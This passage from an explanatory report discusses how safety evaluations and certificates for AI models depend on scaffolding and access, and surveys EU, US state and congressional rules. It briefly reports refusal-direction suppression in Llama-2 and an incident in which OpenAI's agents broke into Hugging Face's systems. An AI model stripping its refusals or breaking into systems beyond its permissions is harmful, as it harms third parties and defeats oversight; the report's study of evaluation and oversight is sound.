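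In one thought experiment, two medical services use the same model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before answering. The weights are identical, so a test of the weights alone would give both services the same result, although the second is clearly safer.

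They also tested how scaffolding affects three models, using 180 conversations. One scaffold told the model to help users check its answers. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33. So a scaffold's effect can't be predicted from the scaffold alone either. The experiment measured help with checking answers, not refusals, but scaffolding affects refusals too. After Arditi and colleagues suppressed Llama-2 7B's refusal direction, standard safety instructions restored most of its refusals.

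The paper's evidence comes from benchmarks of outputs, not internal measurements, and its argument applies to internal measurements only in part. A checker who records activations from a bare prompt learns about the bare model, but could instead record them while running the full product, with its instructions and tools. The measurement would then cover both the model and the system around it, though it would still miss much of the context of use, such as whether anyone reviews the answers.

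This limits what a certificate can claim but does not make it worthless. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that evidence about a model is useful for claims about that model. When a developer releases open weights, the model is the product, and anyone can remove the scaffolding. Jiang and colleagues similarly point out that output filters protect a service but not the weights. A certificate for an open model should therefore rest mainly on tests of the weights, and one for a chat service mainly on tests of the whole service.

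### What current rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, comes closest to calling for white-box access. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies.

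Companies that sign the code must have independent outside evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access these evaluators should get as "adequate", and gives the examples of activations, gradients (which show how small changes inside the model affect its output) and scores for the next token.

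Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying it, and that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose matching these three standards to three levels of access: black-box, limited access to internals, and full white-box. Under this mapping, a company could comply in some cases by letting evaluators see only outputs. But the mapping is their own proposal, and they expect the standards to change.

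The code also lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must describe and justify. A company could include an internal measurement in those criteria, but most of the evidence it would need to justify that choice is missing. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by requesting access to them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

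US state laws focus on documents, incident reports and audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A failed internal test does not seem to qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

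Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement doesn't settle what the auditor may examine. None of these state requirements, as described, includes internal measurement or guaranteed white-box access, but the Illinois audits could come to include either.

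Congress is considering three major AI proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a regulator would need some criterion for granting approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

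Outside researchers who work at a company's offices may still lack access to its models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.
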